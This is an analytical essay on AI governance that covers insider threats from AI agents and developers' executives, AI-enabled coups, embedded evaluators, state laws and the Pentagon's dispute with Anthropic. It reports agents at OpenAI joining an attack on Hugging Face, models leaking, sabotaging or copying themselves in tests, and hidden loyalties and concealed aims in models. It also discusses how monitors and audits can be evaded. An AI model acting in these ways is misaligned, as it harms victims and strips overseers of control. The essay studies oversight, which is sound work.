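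Their evidence comes largely from experiments in which models leaked information, sabotaged work or tried to copy themselves. They caution that a model that does this in a staged test may not do it in ordinary use. The attack on Hugging Face is stronger evidence because nobody staged it, but it fits the definition only partly, since the agents were insiders at OpenAI and outsiders at Hugging Face.

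Pistillo and colleagues go too far when they call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. An employer can put a model, but not a job applicant, through thousands of staged temptations before giving it any work, though the model may notice that it is being tested and behave better than usual. On the other hand, a model has no career to lose and can't go to prison.

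Copies of a model are also more alike than any two employees. Suppose each of two guards has a 1 per cent chance of going along with a theft. If they decide independently, the chance that both will is one in 10,000. Two copies of one model in the same situation may well make the same choice, which would put the chance closer to one in 100. The military's two-person rule would give much less protection if both guards were copies of the same model. At OpenAI, well over half of the agents joined the attack.

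Anthropic already counts AI systems as insiders in its plan to search its development logs for suspicious behaviour. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI developers also treats theft or sabotage by a model as an insider threat. Both approaches depend on monitoring, but no company has enough staff to review everything that thousands of agents do, so other AI models will do much of the reviewing.

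Delaney and colleagues want developers to report how much known bad behaviour these AI monitors catch and how often they raise false alarms. Suppose agents complete a million tasks and do something dangerous in 100 of them. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of the dangerous tasks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones would produce 90 real warnings and about 10,000 false ones. Security staff would have to check about 110 false alarms for every real one, and the monitor would still miss ten dangerous tasks.

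## Whether a developer's governance can stop its own executives

A chief executive can get around many of the controls that would catch an engineer. He appoints the head of security, can grant exceptions to the rules, and decides much of what the board hears. If monitoring software flags his account, the alert goes to people who work for him. At Trenchant, for example, Peter Williams could read the activity logs and oversaw the inquiry into his own thefts.

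Nobody has proved that an AI developer's chief executive secretly misused a model, so the evidence on whether anyone could stop such misuse is mostly indirect.

### Seizing power with few helpers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives the most detailed account of what such an executive might do. It argues that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power in an established democracy.

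Its argument starts with how many people a coup needs. Even a dictator relies on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse an order or warn others. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but they are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers stay loyal to the country's institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same.

A leader now has to persuade people to carry out his orders, but AI systems that obey only him could replace them. Forethought worries most about armies, where autonomous weapons could take the place of soldiers. A coup wouldn't require a fully automated army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out. Employees of an AI developer could lose their power in the same way. OpenAI's staff were able to reverse Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023 because the company was worth little without them, which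 would no longer be true if AI could do their jobs.

A model might also have a hidden loyalty, meaning a concealed disposition to serve a particular person or group while appearing to work for its users or its government. Forethought thinks executives of AI developers are the people most likely to arrange this, though it accepts that giving a prominent model a hidden loyalty today without anyone noticing would be very difficult.

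A few people might have sole access to the strongest models during internal deployment. An executive could demand access without monitoring, arguing that it would make him more productive or reduce the company's legal risk. He might then have better help with hacking, weapons design and political strategy than anyone trying to stop him, including the auditors who check the company's models.

Forethought's argument also applies to presidents and generals, and it counts against merging the developers into one national project. The government would have a single supplier for all its AI, and nobody outside the project would know enough to check that supplier's models. Forethought acknowledges that a merger could slow the race between developers and protect models better from foreign spies, but it would still avoid a merger unless one was necessary to reduce other risks.

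Most of its recommendations aim to restore the human checks that AI would remove. It says developers should have different teams control different stages of a model's development, have several people review the code, and design security that even senior executives can't bypass. It also says governments should buy military AI from several suppliers and never let one person command enough of it to stage a coup.

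Some of this advice conflicts with protection against theft, which is easier when fewer people can use a model. As a compromise, Forethought proposes sharing dangerous abilities with several trusted groups instead of the public. For example, the people who defend critical computer systems would get access to a model's hacking abilities first, and more than one organisation would monitor how they used that access.

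### How likely is a coup?

Forethought's scenarios require AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as hacking and strategy. No developer's AI did so across the board by late 2026. But METR, the nonprofit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR thought much of the speedup came from AI's own help. It also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). An executive therefore still needs researchers, who can refuse to help or tell others what is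 happening.

A company also depends on the state it would be trying to overthrow. Its data centres need electricity and other companies' chips, and the police can enter them. Forethought replies that an executive with a large enough lead could hack military systems or secretly build weapons. That is possible in principle, but a head of state would need to do much less because he already commands soldiers and, in the United States, can order a nuclear strike alone. The argument therefore seems stronger for presidents than for chief executives.

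A coup also needs several unlikely things to happen together. Suppose it requires AI far better than human experts, one developer well ahead of the rest, an executive who wants to seize power, and safeguards that all fail. If each had a 30 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 0.8 per cent. But they probably aren't independent. An AI that could improve itself might quickly give one developer a large lead, which would make the safeguards harder to enforce. If the chances of a large lead and of the safeguards failing were each 60 per cent, the chance of all four would be about 3 per cent. These figures are invented, and nobody has data for better ones, but even 0.8 per cent would be an alarming risk of losing a democracy.

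Forethought also expects many leaders to be opportunists, who would try to seize power only if an easy chance arose. If so, a safeguard that a determined plotter could remove might still prevent most attempts.

An executive could use an unreleased model for smaller abuses than a coup, such as reading a rival's email, trading shares on what he learns, or finding material to blackmail a regulator. He would need no army and perhaps only one or two helpers, so whether anyone could stop him matters even to people who find a coup far-fetched.

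### Who can switch off the controls

The military's two-person rule works partly because neither officer wrote it and neither can dismiss the other. In a company, both people who must approve an action may report to the chief executive. At Anthropic, the chief executive is one of the two officials who decide whether a model's risk assessment is good enough. Requiring a second signature restrains him only if he can't dismiss the other signer.

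Sharma suggests requiring anyone who overrides a safeguard to record their name and reasons before the release, so that a chief executive can't wait until afterwards to explain. That would at least leave evidence, but someone outside management would have to read it.

Access logs have a similar weakness. They record who used which model and for what, but the administrators who can delete them work for the executive. Copying each entry immediately to an outside body would make later tampering much easier to detect. Forethought wants developers to tell trusted outsiders who is using their AI, for what, and with how much computing power. No large developer is publicly known to have given outsiders a complete log.

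Even a tamper-proof log covers only the computers connected to it, so an outside body would also need to know how many chips the company has. If a developer owned 100,000 chips and the log covered 97,000, the other 3,000 might be under repair or might be running a private project, and someone would have to inspect them in person to find out.

Board committees rely on what others tell them. OpenAI's safety committee can stop the company from releasing a model, but an executive can use a model privately without releasing it. Anthropic's committee will probably learn of a secret project only from a log or an employee.

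### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees are the people most likely to notice an executive's misuse. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. In a post in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company blamed his firing on how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety groups. He denied sharing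 any company secrets, and the three researchers wrote in a public letter that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI gave a different account in a statement reported in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and declined to discuss the details.

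Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing secrets or embarrassing former staff. It also had good reason to be strict at the time, since it found the hidden recorder in its executives' meeting room on 30 September. Nobody has connected the dismissals with the recorder, though, and an employer that wanted to silence critics could make the same statement.

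The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR, but in November it signed a new agreement with METR. They also feared that OpenAI would weaken its promise to admit outside evaluators, and the access it announced that month was narrower than Altman had promised.

OpenAI's management investigated the researchers and then judged them. The three sent their letter to the board and its safety committee, but no independent review of the evidence has become public. A director who doesn't work for management could examine the evidence and publish only a conclusion. The company's secrets would be protected, and the remaining staff would learn whether it was safe to speak. Without such a review, even a justified dismissal may discourage people from reporting an executive.

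OpenAI had lost safety staff before. In the spring of 2024, Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight recent departures of people known for their concerns about safety, including both leaders of a team set up to control very advanced AI. OpenAI then closed the team. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left, said he had given up shares to remain free to criticise the company. At least four of the eight do not appear to have signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return. Resigning can alert the public, but it also removes the employees most likely to refuse an order.

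Transformer also cites a Washington Post report that the investigation into Altman's conduct gave employees no confidential way to share what they knew. Whistleblower protection laws help only if employees can reach someone independent of the person they are reporting.

### What outside evaluators can see

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators and give them much the same access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Until then, evaluators had often tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had an interest in the outcome because it hoped to become an evaluator,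 and later did. But its argument is sound and applies equally to an executive who misuses a model before release.

Anthropic moved first, and by 15 October it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question.

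Anthropic stated in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should be independent and, for example, hold no shares in the company they examine. Its choice of Accenture is harder to defend by that standard. Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Unlike Accenture, METR takes no payment for its evaluations. It relies on donations, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

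METR has shown that an outsider with deep access will contradict the company it is reviewing. In November it published two reports on Anthropic, based on work that began before the September promise. After examining internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewing staff, it concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated how much development was speeding up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

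*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't easily check METR's reasoning. McCandlish defended withholding the details, saying they would show rivals how to go faster, but he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His reason is plausible, and METR was at least free to describe what kinds of evidence were missing.

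OpenAI's programme is more limited. On 16 November it announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire will examine models during training, mainly to inform OpenAI's researchers, and METR will concentrate on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed all four choices but thought the terms fell short of Altman's promise. According to Apollo's summary of its terms, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), a team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can disclose any refusal by OpenAI to confirm something.

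The rule on conversations is more restrictive. If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who wanted to report the chief executive would therefore have to let the company know first. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

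None of OpenAI's four evaluators has been publicly assigned to check what executives do with its models. Apollo will test whether models could secretly work against their developer's intentions. Those tests would cover many hidden loyalties, but a model that openly obeyed a chief executive's improper orders might pass them. METR's broader access at Anthropic gives it a better chance of noticing such orders.

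The companies also choose their evaluators and could decline to renew the agreements. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the programmes may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a developer's decisions. Still, an executive who suddenly expelled an evaluator would have to explain why to the public and his own staff, which makes this safeguard harder to remove quietly than an internal one.

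### Models that refuse their own maker

A model might refuse to help, as a soldier or an engineer can. In January 2026, Anthropic published what it calls a constitution for its Claude models, which describes how they should behave and is also used to train them. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help anyone take power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude is meant to consider whether the person is using fair means such as elections, whether courts and the press can still hold them to account, and whether the action is open or secret.

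Forethought had recommended rules of this kind nine months earlier. If developers replace employees with models, a model's refusal could partly replace an employee's. But a model is often given only a small part of a plan. Finding a flaw in a computer system may be the first step in repairing or attacking it, and some steps towards taking power look like ordinary lobbying. Forethought therefore wants developers to review patterns of use over many sessions as well. It also warns that a model that refuses too many legitimate requests would give an executive a good excuse for removing the rule.

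The executive might also be able to have the model retrained so that it no longer refuses. Anthropic wants Claude to object openly to orders it thinks wrong but not to resist when the company corrects or retrains it. This is reasonable, because a model with bad judgment would be very dangerous if nobody could change it, but it means that whoever controls retraining ultimately controls what the model refuses. The constitution also covers Anthropic's general-purpose models, and some of the company's specialised models don't fully follow it. The unfiltered "helpful-only" models are another way around a refusal.

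The rule still offers some protection against an executive, because to get around it he would need someone to retrain the model or give him a different version, and that person might ask why.

### Searching a model for a hidden aim

Auditors can look for a hidden loyalty before anyone relies on a model. In the best-known test of whether they could find one, a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and colleagues built into a model the concealed aim of giving whatever answers it believed its training would have scored highly, even if users wouldn't want them. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where chocolate didn't belong.

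Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it failed. This suggests that access matters a great deal, but only one team had restricted access, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky.

Anthropic researchers later built an AI auditor and gave it the same problem. It found the cause in 13 per cent of single attempts, and in 42 per cent when another system combined the results of many attempts. Auditing by AI is cheap enough to repeat on every new model, but a clean result from a tool like this offers only modest reassurance. If there were a 10 per cent chance that a model had a hidden aim, and an audit found such aims 42 per cent of the time with no false alarms, a clean audit would lower the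 chance only to about 6 per cent. An audit that found them three times in four would lower it to under 3 per cent.

Both experiments were probably easier for the auditors than a real case would be. The model's odd aim affected its ordinary answers, so auditors had plenty of chances to notice it. The experimenters also wanted a fair contest, whereas a chief executive with something to hide could restrict what auditors saw. Forethought recommends giving auditors the model's internals and training data, and ideally the code and records of how the company made the model. If a company refuses, Forethought suggests that the company's own staff audit with full access while outsiders audit with less. That is a weak fallback against an executive, because the staff with full access work for the executive.

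Auditors also need to know that the model they checked is the one the company later uses. Forethought recommends taking a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's weights that changes if anyone alters the weights, and keeping copies in several safe places. Like the logs, the copies help most if the executive can't access all of them.

### A chief executive's private project

Suppose the chief executive of a large AI developer wants to read the private messages of a senator who is about to vote on an AI law. He tells two engineers to give him an unreleased model without its safety filters, and says they must keep quiet because it is for a confidential security project. He plans to use 500 chips for 90 days, which would cost about $3.2 million at $3 per chip per hour. If the company spends $30 billion a year on computing, that is roughly 0.01 per cent of the total, so the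 finance department probably won't notice.

| Who might learn of it | What they might see | What they could do | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two engineers | The order and the missing filters, but not the purpose | Refuse, or tell a director | He can dismiss them |
| Security staff | An unusual copy of the model and a signed exception | Ask the board whether it knows | Their manager reports to him |
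| Staff who allocate chips | A small project with no description | Ask what it is for | Secret projects are common |
| The model | Requests to break into private accounts | Refuse | He has a version that rarely refuses |
| Outside evaluators | The project, if it runs on systems they can see | Investigate and publish | It may be outside their agreed task |
| Directors | Nothing, until somebody tells them | Investigate and dismiss him | He may control the votes that elect them |

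The engineers are the best hope, although they know too little to be sure anything is wrong. Suppose five employees see something odd and each has a 20 per cent chance of telling an independent director. If they decide separately, the chance that at least one does is about 67 per cent. If each employee's chance drops to 5 per cent because they have recently watched colleagues lose their jobs after talking to outsiders, the chance that at least one tells a director falls to about 23 per cent. If instead AI has replaced four of the five and the remaining employee is as willing as in the first case, the chance is 20 per cent.

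Once a director has been told, the board's chance of stopping the chief executive depends on the company. Mark Zuckerberg could replace Meta's directors. Directors at OpenAI and Anthropic would have a better chance, but they would need the staff's support, as OpenAI's directors learned in 2023. With a copy of the logs that the chief executive couldn't alter, directors could show employees what he had done before asking them to work for someone else.

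## Government oversight of AI developers in practice

A government might stop an AI developer's chief executive when the company's directors can't or won't. By late 2026 the European Union and California had laws in force binding the largest AI developers, while the US federal government relied mainly on voluntary promises. Federal agencies were also customers of the developers, and the Pentagon barred Anthropic from defence work after the company insisted on limits on military use of its models.

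### Powers in force and powers to come

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has the widest formal powers. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce those rules until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

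Fines will probably come slowly. The Commission opened a case against X under a different technology law in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. An AI developer could release many models in that time, so the Commission's power to demand documents may matter more at first than its power to punish.

The AI Act also exempts military uses and most research and testing before a model goes on the market. It is therefore uncertain how much the Commission could do about a model that only the developer's own staff use.

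California's SB 53 directly covers AI developers' internal use of their own models. Since January 2026, it has required the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Normally every three months, they must also send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from using their models internally. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

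The law defines such incidents narrowly. Theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, and the same is true of losing control of a model. A spy could copy a developer's best model and the company might not have to tell the state. The Hugging Face break-in isn't known to have injured anyone, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it either. (A model that deceives its developer to escape controls can count without an injury, but only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.)

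SB 53 also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of these incidents, if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague who can investigate. It doesn't mention reports to outside evaluators such as METR, so the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed might be protected for warning their managers but not for what they told METR. An engineer ordered by a chief executive to set up a secret project might not be covered at all, although other California laws protect workers who report crimes.

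The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 18 minutes. The maximum European fine for the same company would be $900 million.

Enforcement is also difficult because the company writes the plan it must follow, and vague wording makes violations harder to detect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a campaign group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous.

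California passed further laws on auditing in 2026, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

| Source of the rules | In force | What it asks of developers | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | Documents, tests, control of serious risks | Yes |
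| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | A published plan, incident reports, summaries of internal risks | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Much the same, with faster reports | No |
| Federal order of June 2026 | Voluntary | Access for the government before release | No |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Voluntary | Internal controls, auditors and a committee | No |

### How long Australia waited

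Victims of breaches by AI agents may not hear about them for months. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government website, a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI became aware of the breach in August and told the Australian government in September.

Those dates put the whole delay at between two and four months. The part after OpenAI discovered the incident could have lasted from a day to two months, so the months alone don't show whether OpenAI would have met a 15-day deadline. But a reporting deadline starts only when the company discovers the incident, and discovery took at least a month, which only better monitoring of the agents could have shortened.

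The existing laws might not have helped Australia anyway. Developers report to a state office under California's law and to the European Commission under the EU's, and neither system requires them to tell a foreign government that one of its websites has been breached.

### Federal promises and task forces

At the end of September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House accord. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. The companies promised controls to track what their models can do, internal teams to run the controls, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). By early December they had agreed to have the teams and auditors in place by the end of the year. The White House said they wanted the committee to meet by 31 January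 2027.

The companies themselves promised to set up the committee that is supposed to judge whether they have kept the accord. The reactor owners' inspections of each other worked partly because a regulator could shut down a plant, but the accord has nothing comparable.

In October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". It also includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force will consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

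Clayton once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, so he has experience regulating companies. But he now oversees intelligence agencies that want the strongest models for themselves. The Cairo Review cites reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Trump also gave the force the job of keeping America ahead in AI, which could conflict with telling a developer to slow down.

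In November the Justice Department announced a task force that will coordinate its AI cases and recommend which to prioritise. It will also advise on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force can ask prosecutors to notify it when they want to open an AI investigation and before they seek charges. Such notice could stop two offices from duplicating each other's work, but it also gives political appointees an early chance to discourage a case against a favoured company.

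An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, confirmed to Reuters in September that the agency has its own inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can demand documents and take action against companies that mislead the public, so it could punish a false claim about safety. It has no specific authority to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

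The most forceful federal intervention had no clear legal basis. In mid-2026 the government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, a public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. The Cairo Review cites reports that Amazon's cloud division, which sells access to Anthropic's models, had told officials about a possible way around the safeguards. The government gave no public details, and Anthropic said the problem was too limited to justify broad restrictions.

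The government can therefore restrict a model in practice, and probably faster than the Commission could. But outsiders can't tell whether this restriction was justified, or even which official had the authority to impose it. Some AI executives reportedly now believe the government expects early access to their models, although the June order made such access voluntary.

### The Pentagon's demand

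American military and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon's contract terms banned using them for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. These limits were only contractual, because once Anthropic had delivered a model, it could not see what the Pentagon asked the model or shut the model down.

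The Pentagon initially accepted the limits. While they were in place, it gave Anthropic a top-secret security clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The government did not dispute this history, which Judge Rita Lin set out in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

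In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. For example, American agencies can buy people's location records from data brokers without a warrant. Few agencies have the staff to combine such records into a profile of every citizen, but AI might make that practical.

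On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would either label the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. Lin pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

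Amodei refused. On the afternoon of 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, one of his under secretaries, told Amodei in an email about the contract wording that "we are very close here".

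The order reached well beyond the military. The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs stopped using Claude. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use it, and the agency that oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories told Anthropic to stop work. Yet by April officials were discussing Mythos with Anthropic, and the National Security Agency was reportedly using it.

### Two courts and two laws

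The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. It won in California in August and lost in Washington, D.C., in September.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the law require bad intent? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
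| Why the Pentagon acted | To retaliate for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| The Pentagon's procedural errors | Harmful | Harmless |
| Result | The court permanently blocked the designation | The designation stands |

The law in the D.C. case has the broader definition of a supply-chain risk, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought both laws required malicious intent, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains.

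The courts also disagreed about the evidence. The government's whole risk assessment was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions that Anthropic challenged. By August the government had abandoned its main claim, that Anthropic could access models the Pentagon was already running. The D.C. majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the models and could in theory supply altered versions.

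The majority also relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. According to Lin, the researchers had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the operation, but Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

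At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude a "fundamental black box", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Being unable to see how a model works is a fair reason for the military to be careful with AI, but it applies equally to competitors' models. In the California case, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other model of its kind.

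The disagreement over motive is harder to settle. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the D.C. court's view, because he tied the threat to one contract term and did not mention Anthropic's public statements. But in his announcement three days later, he attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and the memo listed the company's hostility in the press among the reasons for the designation. The Pentagon may well have wanted both to win the negotiation and to punish Anthropic for its criticism.

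The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), warns that the D.C. ruling could reach far beyond AI. It asks whether a logistics company would become a supply-chain risk by refusing to send its staff into a war zone without enough protection.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse expects this one to succeed because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can order its contractors to remove Claude from their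 work for it.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI

Voters can't remove the chief executive of Anthropic as they can a president. Sam Altman raised this point during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, when he called for a debate about whether elected governments or unelected companies should have more power over advanced AI. The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry* argues that a democratic state has a legitimacy no company can have, because the state exists to serve all its people and answers to them.

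There is also a practical argument for leaving the decision to the government. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its usage limits. Lin saw no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond those limits, but commanders in the middle of an operation can't wait for a company to decide whether to grant an exception.

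Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of AI also help the government. A think tank aligned with Trump cited those warnings when it urged the full court not to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). If AI is as dangerous as Anthropic claims, it's harder to argue that a private company should set the rules for using AI in war.

Anthropic's supporters worry about what "lawful" allows. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes a Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If so, accepting Anthropic's two limits would have constrained the Pentagon little. But the Pentagon's rule on human judgment in autonomous weapons is largely department policy,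 which a defence secretary can change without Congress. The public would also struggle to learn whether a secret surveillance programme had stayed within the law.

The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, and employees of OpenAI and Google, according to the court records in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The employees supported Anthropic even though their own companies might gain business if it lost.

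The refusal was a weak check on the military, though, because the Pentagon could buy from other companies. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised these concerns. The refusal did make the demand public, so judges, voters and Congress could examine it.

The Pentagon should be able to choose another supplier if it dislikes Anthropic's terms, and Lin agreed that it could. A company should also be able to refuse a sale without losing unrelated customers. Anthropic argues that the D.C. ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Bostrom counted the ability of companies and governments to block each other as an advantage of private ownership. That advantage shrinks if a company can lose its government business and some of its private customers for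 refusing.

Congress could write limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that apply to every supplier and that the next defence secretary couldn't remove alone. That would be more democratic than what either side prefers, and neither a contract nor a defence secretary's memo is a good way to settle these rules.

### Staff, access and independence

Government oversight worked best in nuclear power, where the regulator had enough specialists, could inspect the plants itself, and could shut one down. AI regulators lack much of this expertise, access, and authority.

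The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two inspectors at each of more than 50 nuclear plants, over 100 in total. The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission responsible for the most capable models, had roughly 125 staff in 2025, many of whom worked on other subjects. AI companies pay far more than governments do, so regulators struggle to hire people who could build a leading model themselves. A similar shortage led the US aviation regulator to rely on Boeing's own engineers.

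American officials also have less access than nuclear inspectors. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models only if their developers agree, and California gets written summaries. The six METR employees inside Anthropic come closest to resident nuclear inspectors, but Anthropic invited them, and METR has no power to order changes. The European Commission can demand access to a model, though it has had that power only since August.

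The federal government's independence is the most doubtful of the three. In 2025 Trump dismissed two FTC commissioners and a member of the NRC, although Congress had designed both bodies to be independent of the president. In a smaller example of his influence, the NRC refused to use Claude one day after his announcement, although it had no part in his quarrel with Anthropic. The European Commission is more independent of American developers because it doesn't buy weapons from them or answer to Trump. But it has leverage only over companies that want to sell in Europe, and American officials have threatened trade retaliation over other European technology rules.

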